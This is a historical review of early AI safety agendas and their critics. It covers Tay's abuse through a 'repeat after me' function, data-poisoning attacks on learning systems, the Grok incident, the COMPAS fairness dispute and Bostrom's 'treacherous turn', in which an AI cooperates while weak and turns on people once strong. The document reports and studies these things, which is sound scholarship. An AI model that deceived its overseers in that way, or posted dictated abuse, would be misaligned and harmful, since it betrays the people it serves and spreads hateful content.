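Lawrence also objected to Bostrom's assumption that a machine would pursue one "final goal". Machine learning systems do have objective functions, Lawrence wrote, but these work well only for simple tasks such as classification, and even the rewards in reinforcement learning tend to be specific to one task. People juggle many goals that sometimes conflict, and weigh them by values that change. He argued that a machine with one crude goal would do worse than people in some respect, so it wouldn't count as superintelligent.

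The last step is about what the word "superintelligent" means. A machine much better than people at engineering and finance could do a great deal of damage even if its crude goals meant it didn't count as superintelligent. The earlier steps describe the agendas' problem fairly well. Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down human preferences in full, and observe that nobody can even turn a body of law into a formula. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest, but warn that some bad behaviour may score well on all of them. Both groups had therefore already accepted this point and saw it as a reason for concern.

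Lawrence also objected to Bostrom's account of how an intelligent machine would respond to uncertainty. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine that has to make a million paperclips keeps going after the millionth because it can never be entirely certain that it has finished. Lawrence argued that predictions about a complicated world quickly become unreliable as they reach further ahead, and that more computing power soon stops helping. He thought a sensible agent that was unsure what its actions would achieve would instead save its energy and wait.

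The 2016 agendas contain several attempts to build machines like that. Taylor and colleagues include two topics with this aim, asking a human in unclear cases and "mild" optimisation. Amodei and colleagues suggest an agent that is unsure what its reward is and assumes that a random change to the world is more likely to be bad than good. Lawrence expected caution to come with intelligence, while these researchers thought someone would have to design it. The experiments on fooled image classifiers supported the researchers' view, since those networks classified meaningless pictures with extremely high confidence.

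Lawrence found another gap in how Bostrom treats combinations of people and machines. Bostrom takes seriously the idea of copying a whole human brain into software but dismisses direct links between brains and computers as too difficult. Lawrence replied that anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it would have learned to connect machines to it long before, not least because patients with spinal injuries need such connections. He also expected AI to demand more of people for a while, just as computers had once increased paper use in offices that were supposed to become paperless. Doctors, for example, would have to understand data much better. The agendas contain almost nothing about combining people and machines. The closest is a sentence by Russell and colleagues about how to divide tasks within teams of humans and computers.

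Finally, Lawrence doubted that anyone could prepare in detail for a technology so far off. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that Americans would reach the moon, but he thought a giant gun would send them there. This objection applies most strongly to the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The two agendas of 2016 were attempts to avoid Verne's mistake by starting from methods that already existed.

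The review appeared too late to affect the agendas of 2014 and 2015, and only weeks before *Concrete Problems*, which cites both Lawrence and Davis as critics of speculative discussion. Its warning is strongest on personal data, where it describes a mechanism that was already at work. It is less specific about the remedy, because its proposal to reform the rules on data gives lawyers a starting point but doesn't include an experiment that computer scientists could run.

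### What friendlier reviewers wanted

Ben Goertzel and Miles Brundage both took the possibility of superintelligence seriously, so disbelief doesn't explain their complaints. Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI himself and expected it within one or two decades. In *Superintelligence*, an article with the same main title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accused Bostrom of showing that a catastrophe was possible and then writing as if it were probable. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel answered that the machines people build won't be a random sample of possible minds, because people will teach them and work with them, and that will shape their goals.

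He also thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken the dangers of machines that maximise a reward for the dangers of AI in general. Amodei and colleagues partly concede this, saying that they concentrate on reinforcement learning and on systems trained with labelled examples, and that other kinds of AI are possible. Russell and colleagues did cover teaching values to machines. They propose research on machines that infer what people want from how they behave, and on methods inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values.

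Goertzel's most useful suggestion, only a few lines long, was to study Bostrom's "treacherous turn" experimentally. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Goertzel saw no particular reason to expect this, but he pointed out that researchers could investigate it with simulations and with AIs well below the human level. They could study under what conditions agents behave this way and whether it matters how their makers treat them. None of the agendas proposes that experiment. The MIRI agendas approach deception through theory, and Goertzel remarked that none of MIRI's theorems yet had practical implications. The reward-hacking experiments in *Concrete Problems* concern a different failure.

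No doubter gave a more specific warning than this one, which came out more than half a year before the 2016 agendas. Goertzel knew the people concerned, having organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012. Still, there was a decent reason to pass over the idea. The learning agents of 2015 played video games and had no concept of an overseer, so an experiment might have shown only whatever treachery the experimenter had built in.

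In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015), then at Arizona State University, thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risks of AI, but he found too little in it about what to do next. Bostrom says that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but gives little idea of which ones or how. He wants AI projects to collaborate, but doesn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in each other or how to make engineers more conscious of safety.

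Russell and colleagues ask which AI policies are worth studying and suggest criteria for choosing among them, such as whether anyone could enforce them. Brundage's question about companies doesn't appear in their agenda or the other three. Armstrong and colleagues had pointed to the same gap with their race model in 2013, and Brundage had turned it into something a social scientist could investigate. Another of his reasons for starting soon was that AI already affected billions of people every day, so he thought more democratic ways of designing and governing it might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

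## What did the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot show, and could it have been predicted?

In March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* came out, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Many people immediately said the company should have predicted this. Whether they were right is a separate question from whether safety researchers should have learned something from Tay.

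### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. The company meant it to entertain people aged 18 to 24 and wanted to use it for research on how computers understand conversation. Before the release, Microsoft researcher Kati London said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

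A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay on 4chan, a message board popular with internet trolls, and urged others to flood it with racist and misogynistic messages. They used a function called "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever a user dictated. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark and turned to "repeat after me" when Tay declined to comment on such issues. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and people soon tried it with a picture of Hitler.

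Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of AI failures. Microsoft then took it offline. Its first statement, which Snopes (2016) reproduces, attributed the bot's inappropriate replies to the way some people were treating it. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tay then repeatedly told people they were too fast and should take a rest.

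Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his colleagues had built in a lot of filtering, studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay, and stress-tested it. Microsoft's XiaoIce chatbot, which some 40 million people were using in China, was also an encouraging precedent. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

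Parts of this account are doubtful. The magazine Reason questioned whether the abuse was coordinated, since people can send a chatbot rude messages without coordinating. In Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018), Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, said the company hadn't planned for how Tay would perform in the open world. That is hard to reconcile with extensive testing, unless nearly all the testers were well-meaning. This may be what happened, since Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience.

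### How Tay learned is still unclear

Lee did not say what the oversight was, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out. Outsiders have had to guess, and they disagree about whether Tay learned any of the abuse.

A post on a security blog, *Repeat After Me*, argues that poor quality control caused Tay's failure. According to the post, Microsoft's engineers used a set of ready-made conversational rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, or something similar. They added some rules against trolls but failed to remove the one that made the bot repeat what users told it, so trolls could dictate what Tay said.

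This can't explain everything Tay posted. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post cites this as a bad answer that nobody had dictated. But the reply isn't good evidence that trolls had taught Tay, because the program could have assembled it from text that Microsoft loaded before the launch, which included public data and material from improvisational comedians.

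BuzzFeed News states that Tay absorbed the dictated phrases and later reused them with other people. Rivas and colleagues say the same, but they relied on press reports, so theirs isn't an independent confirmation. The best support is Fortune's report that Microsoft's own staff found no safeguards on the kind of data Tay would take in and build on. MIT Technology Review (2016) accepted that Tay reused people's words but doubted that recording, slicing and reassembling them counted as "learning".

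If Tay only repeated what people dictated, Microsoft needed a better check on what the program posted. If Tay learned the abuse, Microsoft also needed a check on what Tay learned from, and the incident was data poisoning, which means corrupting a system by tampering with the examples it learns from. Different earlier evidence bears on whether each problem was foreseeable.

### The verdicts came afterwards

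Caroline Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, criticized Tay the day after its launch. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, the designers are at fault. She noted that Tay had careful scripted answers about Eric Garner, a black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, but apparently none about rape or domestic violence. She considered it a gross oversight to assume that users would be polite on a site with Twitter's history of harassment.

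On 25 March the journalist Sarah Jeong published interviews with people who made Twitter bots as a hobby or an art. Rosenberg (2016), in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, quotes several of them. Darius Kazemi said Tay's creators should have generated a million replies, read as many as they could and redesigned the bot to avoid the bad ones. A botmaker who goes by thricedotted was amazed that anyone would let a program consume unvetted data. Boing Boing quotes Rob Dubbin, whose bot Olivia Taters replied only to people who followed it. He still had to keep adjusting it because it made offensive remarks that got past his filters.

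Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, made the most ambitious claim in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argued that software that learns from the public always has this sort of vulnerability. Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular attack, they wrote, but it should have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected. This argument is too general, because it would fit any failure of any learning program. It would also have applied to XiaoIce, which had been talking to millions of people without a comparable disaster.

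Their practical advice is better. They wanted people to monitor Tay's output for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public would never see the offensive tweets. Even at 100 tweets a minute, about eight people working at a time could have kept up if each could judge a tweet in five seconds. Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet less.

In Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, however, Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a bot that painted pictures for Twitter users, said that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem. He said a list of permitted replies would work, but would remove the unpredictability that made such bots interesting. If he was right, better filters would have reduced the damage without preventing it, and the more important decision was whether to put such a bot on Twitter at all.

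All these people already knew that Tay had failed, so writing published before 23 March 2016 is a better test of whether Microsoft could have predicted the failure.

### What was public before the launch

Kazemi had given much the same advice years earlier. *The strange journey of Metaphor-a-Minute* (2012) reports that he was already keeping racist and sexist words out of one of his bots. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) released his list of banned words as free software that a programmer could install with one command. He warned that a Twitter bot that reuses text it finds might post something very inappropriate, and that no filter is perfect.

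His filter rejects any text that contains a banned string of letters, even inside a longer word, so it blocks "homogenous" and "Pakistan". He accepted this for his own bots, but Microsoft could hardly have released a chatbot that couldn't mention Pakistan. The filter would have caught many of the slurs, but not the answer about Ricky Gervais or a denial of the Holocaust, which use only ordinary words. Microsoft had some filters of its own for vulgarity, so it had evidently heard part of this warning.

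Coca-Cola had a more similar accident in February 2015, when it advertised a campaign against online negativity during the Super Bowl. *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt* (Gayle, 2015) reported that if people tagged a tweet #MakeItHappy, an automated account would turn its words into a cheerful picture. A writer at the news site Gawker noticed that this let anyone choose the words Coca-Cola posted. Her former colleague Read recalls that she sent the account a white nationalist slogan, which it posted in the shape of a balloon dog.

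Gawker then built a bot that fed the account Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. For a couple of hours, Coca-Cola's account posted the text in the form of smiling bananas and cats playing drums, according to *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf*. The company suspended the campaign the next day. The account only repeated strangers' words under a famous name and did not learn from them. Tay's "repeat after me" feature repeated users' words in the same way on Twitter 13 months later.

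Computer scientists had studied data poisoning for a decade before Tay. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues, distinguished attacks that corrupt what a system learns from attacks that only probe a finished system for weaknesses. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues tested the first kind on SpamBayes, a program that learns to recognise junk email. The attacker sends junk messages stuffed with ordinary words. A filter trained on them learns to treat those words as signs of junk and starts to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

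Battista Biggio and two colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) how to design the most damaging example. Suppose a program learns from a training set D. The attacker adds one example x with a false label y, and looks for the x that maximises

L(x) = the error, on separate test data, of a program trained on D and (x, y)

The attacker starts from an ordinary example, finds the small change that would raise L the most, makes that change and repeats. In experiments with handwritten digits, a single poisoned example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

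This research covers how trolls may have corrupted Tay, but its remedies don't suit chatbots well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), a survey by Ling Huang and colleagues, describes a defence for spam filters that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter less accurate. That requires trusted examples with known right answers, which are available for spam because each message is either junk or not. A joke has no single right reply, so Microsoft would have had to invent a measure of how much harm each new phrase did.

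Ethicists had also written about bots in more general terms. Miller and colleagues quote their own papers of 2008 and 2011. In the first, they argued that anyone who deploys an artificial agent, such as an internet bot, shares responsibility for the harm it does and can't plead ignorance of how it would behave. In the second, they recommended that such agents be "boringly predictable" and that developers limit the use of neural networks in them. Shortly before Tay's launch, participants in a workshop at the research institute Data & Society warned that bots do things their makers don't anticipate, and mentioned one that had issued a death threat on Twitter. Neither group described users who set out to corrupt a bot.

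Microsoft had the least chance of knowing about the case that most resembles Tay. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made an online game, "Bot or Not?", in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program reused phrases from earlier conversations. Some players worked this out and flooded the program with racist messages, and when Garvan later typed "Hi", it answered with a racial slur. NDTV notes that he told this story only on 24 March 2016, after Tay had failed.

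The table applies the four questions from the discussion of hindsight to this evidence, with Tay's launch as the cut-off date.

| Evidence | Public before the launch? | Specific enough to act on? | Did its reason prove right? | Could Microsoft have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi's word filter, 2013 | yes | yes, for slurs | in part | probably |
| Coca-Cola's campaign, 2015 | yes | yes | yes, for dictated text | yes |
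| Data-poisoning research, 2006–2012 | yes | partly | only if Tay learned from users | yes |
| Papers by Miller and colleagues, 2008 and 2011 | yes | no | too general to tell | possibly |
| Data & Society workshop, 2016 | yes | no | in part | too late to change much |
| Garvan's game, 2014 | no | yes | yes, if Tay learned from users | no |

Coca-Cola's accident meets every criterion. Newspapers in several countries had covered it, and an engineer who had read about it would have known to look for any function that let strangers dictate a company's posts. Microsoft could reasonably have cited XiaoIce as a reason for confidence in most of Tay's design, but it was a weak reason for confidence about Twitter, since Lee himself called the American setting a radically different cultural environment. The abuse of "repeat after me" was therefore foreseeable. The case that Microsoft could have foreseen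 Tay slowly picking up racism from its users is weaker, partly because nobody has established that this happened.

### Was Tay a signal to safety researchers?

Tay came too late to influence the agendas of 2014 and 2015, so it can be used to criticise only the two from 2016. Research on data poisoning is a better basis for criticising the earlier ones. Like adversarial examples, it would have fit easily under Russell and colleagues' security heading.

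The Future of Life Institute, which had released an open letter alongside the *Research Priorities* agenda, responded to Tay almost at once with an article on 27 March. In that article, *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016) was struck that the press blamed the trolls more than the designers. He had some sympathy for the designers, because rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, and a program prevented from learning bad things may also miss good ones.

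But he saw serious problems with blaming the people a system learns from. It may be impossible to trace where the system learned a behaviour. Bad behaviour may come from thousands of small contributions, none of them serious, and some people may teach the system badly without meaning to or even knowing that it is observing them. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption, and thought this would matter far more for educational software or autonomous weapons than for a chatbot.

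Within days of the incident, readers of the institute's website could learn that hostile users might corrupt a learning system, and that this would matter beyond chatbots. But Scherer treated the risk as a problem of legal liability and suggested no research for computer scientists.

*Concrete Problems* cites nothing on Tay. Its closest remark is that a language model might produce offensive text while rating it harmless, and it leaves security and abuse to others. Yet Tay was an accident in the paper's sense, and it illustrates two of the paper's five problems rather well. Microsoft knew what it wanted from Tay but could not check 100 tweets a minute, which is the problem of scalable oversight. It had also tested Tay on one population and released it to another, which is distributional shift.

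Tay also shows a limit of the paper's account of distributional shift. In its notation, p₀ would be the conversations in Microsoft's user studies and p* the conversations on Twitter. Reweighting the user-study conversations to resemble those on Twitter assumes that p* is fixed, but it changed because people experimented, reused whatever made Tay misbehave and told others.

The agenda by Taylor and colleagues does not obviously cover Tay either. It is about making a system serve its operators, and Tay's problems came from users whose aims were the opposite of the operators'.

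Still, researchers had decent reasons to leave Tay out in the summer of 2016. Nobody outside Microsoft knew how it worked, and a careful researcher might hesitate to build on an accident with an unknown cause. Tay was also a crude program. It had no goals and no representation of being overseen, and Microsoft could switch it off at any time, so it offered no evidence about systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Leaving out Tay was a small omission compared with leaving out hostile users, since published experiments on spam filters had already given researchers reason to study them.

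### A chatbot failure nine years later

People thought Tay learned from its users' messages as it talked to them. Developers of modern chatbots usually train the model beforehand and leave it unchanged during conversations, so one user's abuse doesn't normally affect how it answers the next. Hostile users can still word their requests to get round a model's restrictions, and developers still release chatbots to millions of strangers whose behaviour they can't fully simulate in testing.

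In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X (formerly Twitter), where Tay had also failed. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed a change to the code around the model. The company said the change had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' existing posts. It included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

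The Grok incident closely resembles Tay's in content, setting and duration, but the cause was partly different. Microsoft had left a function open to abuse, whereas xAI's own instructions encouraged Grok to echo the posts around it. A check on training data would not have helped, because the fault lay outside the model. Kazemi's advice to generate and read a great many replies before release would have been useful in both cases.

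## What did critics of AI's present-day harms say safety research ignored?

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, agreed with many of the doubters that worry about superintelligence was a distraction. Ng and Brooks thought the danger was too far away, but Crawford's reason was that AI was already harming people, mostly people with little say in the debate. Neil Lawrence had made a similar complaint about personal data a month earlier.

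In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 25 June 2016), Kate Crawford wrote that warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, while sexism and racism were entering software that sorts people and chooses which adverts they see. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she noted that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. For people who already face bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

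Crawford's examples included Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, Nikon's software, which had mistaken Asian people's open eyes for a blink, and Hewlett-Packard's web cameras, which had trouble recognising people with dark skin. She called this a data problem, because a program trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognising others. This is distributional shift, one of the five topics in *Concrete Problems*. The remedy of giving extra weight to rare training examples suits it fairly well, so the agenda covered this kind of harm without mentioning race.

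Crawford's essay supports the claim that the harms were real much better than the claim that superintelligence was drawing attention away from them. She gave no evidence that the money or researchers going to superintelligence would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. Research on fairness grew from a one-day workshop in 2014 to two annual conferences in 2018, so interest in superintelligence didn't stop it, though it may have slowed it.

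### The COMPAS dispute

Crawford's most serious example came from *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the exact formula secret. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but one is about whether a parent ever went to prison.

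Judges used such scores when sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, and gave him two years in state prison instead. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that without the score.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with public records to see who faced new charges within two years. The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people. The reporters treated every score above 4 as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

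| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the kind of figure in the last row. A higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, so in that sense COMPAS treated them alike. The two sides also argued about statistical technique. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica defended a test that included people with less than two years of records, whom the table above excludes.

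### Why the two sides could both be right

That September, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict was almost unavoidable. They defined three conditions that a fair risk score might meet:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, about 30% go on to reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who won't reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
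- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires one of those two situations to hold approximately. The proof applies to human judges who estimate risk as much as to software.

In October, Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a simpler version for scores that only sort people into high and low risk. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, and let FNR (the false negative rate) be the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. Let PPV (the positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then for each person flagged correctly, the score flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people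 wrongly. Dividing the number of people flagged wrongly by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is different, FPR must differ too. Suppose that in both groups COMPAS had missed 37% of reoffenders and 61% of the people it flagged had reoffended, which are roughly its overall figures. With reoffending rates (p) of 51% and 39%, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear in any score that met Northpointe's standard and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

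The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in the two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 100 days in jail, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve 22 more days on average than white defendants. She still didn't want courts to abandon such scores, because they tend to be more accurate than professional judgment.

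The calculation also takes p from arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. If they arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is too high relative to the 39%, and a score can look well calibrated while repeating police bias. The formula can't detect this, so somebody has to study how the police produced the data.

### The "blind spot"

Crawford and Calo (2016) asked for that kind of study in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, which *Nature* published in October. Ryan Calo is a law professor, and he and Crawford had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. They wrote that hospitals, courts and employers already used AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its sustained effects on people.

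They thought the usual responses were valuable but insufficient. Companies follow the law and industry practice, and fix problems after the public complains. Designers ask likely users about their values, but generally assume somebody will build the system. Philosophers and commentators discuss thought experiments, such as a superintelligence that takes over or a driverless car that has to choose whom to kill.

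Crawford and Calo wanted a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which would cover all the possible effects of a system on all parties at every stage, from conception and design to use and regulation. One of their examples was the computer-generated "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study they cite, the maps made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. They said a social-systems analysis would include the history of policing behind the data and might include residents' views of that policing. Researchers would also check whether the police used similar techniques to predict misconduct by their own officers.

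Another example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care. Amodei and colleagues would have recognised this as an accident, since they list poorly curated training data as a cause. They would have found it harder to classify the Chicago maps as an accident, because a map could predict shootings perfectly and still lead the police to harass people.

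No one could study "all the possible effects on all parties", so Crawford and Calo's examples show what they wanted better than their definition does. Most of the work they describe would fall to sociologists, lawyers and historians, so their complaint is mainly about what funders supported. They were a little unfair to safety research. They list a "red button" for stopping an AI system among the basic steps that companies take to avoid scrutiny, and cite a technical paper on it co-written by Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the model of the AI race. But Soares and Fallenstein had already explained why it might be hard to build a machine that accepts being stopped.

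### What was public before the agendas

Crawford's essay came out a few days after *Concrete Problems*, the proofs about fairness came out after the essay, and the article in *Nature* came out after all four agendas. None of these can therefore show that the agendas' authors overlooked something, except in the case of Taylor and colleagues, who published a month after Crawford's essay and could have read it.

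The concern was older. On 12 December 2014, eleven days before MIRI released the first agenda, researchers met in Montreal for a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers cited a White House report from earlier that year, which warned that decisions based on large data sets could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They asked how a program could classify people accurately without discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness would be meaningful, and how outsiders could test existing programs.

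mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a participant's blog post, describes the talks. Michael Tschantz reported experiments with fake web users who differed only in their stated sex. Google showed the "men" far more adverts related to jobs paying over $200,000. The blogger pointed out that these were really adverts for career coaching, and that the advertisers might have chosen to target men. Sorelle Friedler spoke about removing bias from a program that ranks job applicants. Leaving out race isn't enough, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal it.

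This event passes the four tests for a warning. It was public before any of the agendas, and it gave researchers who took it seriously several problems to start on. Its organisers' question about formal definitions led to results, as the proofs of 2016 show. Because it took place at a major machine learning conference, researchers in that field could easily have come across it.

The case against *Concrete Problems* is still weak, because Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness and claimed to deal only with accidents. The paper also avoided talk of superintelligence, so Crawford's main complaint hardly applies to it. Amodei and colleagues had a decent reason to leave discrimination to others, since a community was already working on it and the law already prohibited much of it.

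*Research Priorities* is harder to defend. Russell and colleagues covered more than accidents and included a whole section on law and ethics, but they mentioned race only in connection with incomes, even though the magazine version of their agenda appeared a year after the workshop. Their omission of unequal treatment by automated decisions was foreseeable. The two MIRI agendas dealt with the alignment of very capable systems, and discrimination by a credit score had little to do with that subject.

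### Do real accidents respect the boundary?

*Concrete Problems* defines an accident as harm that the designer did not intend, which assumes that the designer's objective was acceptable. COMPAS doesn't fit this definition well, because the dispute was over which objective the designer should have had. No objective function could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica as long as Black and white defendants had different arrest rates.

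*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tests the original paper's categories on real incidents. Raji and Dobbe posted this short workshop paper in 2024, but its references stop in 2020. Their most instructive case is from March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software, which had not identified her as a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

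The car also had a human operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber had a plan for inattentive operators. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved and warn them, but they rarely did so. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that Uber had a working safety mechanism that people neglected to use.

The case shows that a list of technical problems is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. If the software had recognised the woman, she would probably have lived, however careless the managers were. Part of the lesson was available before 2016. Raji and Dobbe cite a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people use and misuse automation, which includes relying on it too much. *Concrete Problems* discusses what to do when people can check a system only occasionally, which is a different problem from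 people not checking when they could.

Another of their cases challenges the word "accident" more directly. Netflix ran a contest to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued because the contest had exposed private records. The company benefited from better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. Amodei and colleagues had recognised that a system's side effects can harm other people, and suggested that an agent should learn to respect everyone's interests. Raji and Dobbe reply that the people in control sometimes know about the harm and go ahead anyway. They want those affected to have a say in what counts as safe. Dobbe was still making a similar objection in 2025, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

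### Two fields, ten years on

Researchers now commonly treat AI safety and AI ethics as separate fields, with the subjects of *Concrete Problems* on one side and those of the Montreal workshop on the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five steps, each linking two co-authors, connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

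The two fields are separate, but less completely than the first figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of the authors in their network had used keywords from both fields. A few well-connected authors provide most of the links between the fields, but this is nearly as true when the field labels are assigned at random.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how 3,555 papers in AI safety and AI ethics treated the other field. They used a language model to rate each paper and checked a sample of the ratings by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that these neither discussed the other field in depth nor combined its ideas with their own. Many of those papers had no particular reason to do so, since a study of bias in lending can be good without mentioning reward hacking. Of the rest,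 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

Neither study measures whether the gap has narrowed since 2016, but there are some signs that it has begun to. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now brings both groups together, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes growing efforts by scholars to map and close the gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics conferences now include work on data poisoning and on bypassing chatbots' restrictions, and that both fields study how machines can learn human values. The fields' subjects seem to have moved closer together than their researchers have. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with robustness, although the camera failures in Crawford's essay were robustness failures.

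## Did the 2016 case for aligning ordinary machine learning expose a gap?

Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study ordinary AI systems because those systems were already affecting people. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, an essay posted on 19 November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should study much the same techniques because those techniques might lead all the way to human-level AI. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

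If Christiano was right, the earliest agenda had a large gap, because it mostly left out machine learning. But he was an unusual critic, since he had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

### The argument of November 2016

Christiano defined prosaic artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would add computing power to existing learning methods and adjust the details. Without predicting that this would happen, he said it was plausible enough to plan for and that nobody would know how to align the result.

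He thought people would most likely train such a system by reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human ability. The obvious alternative, training a system to copy people, would also give it their limits. In an earlier essay, *Scalable AI control*, which the website Arbital reposted, he pointed out that a car trained to copy human drivers would also copy the few hundred milliseconds they take to react to brake lights.

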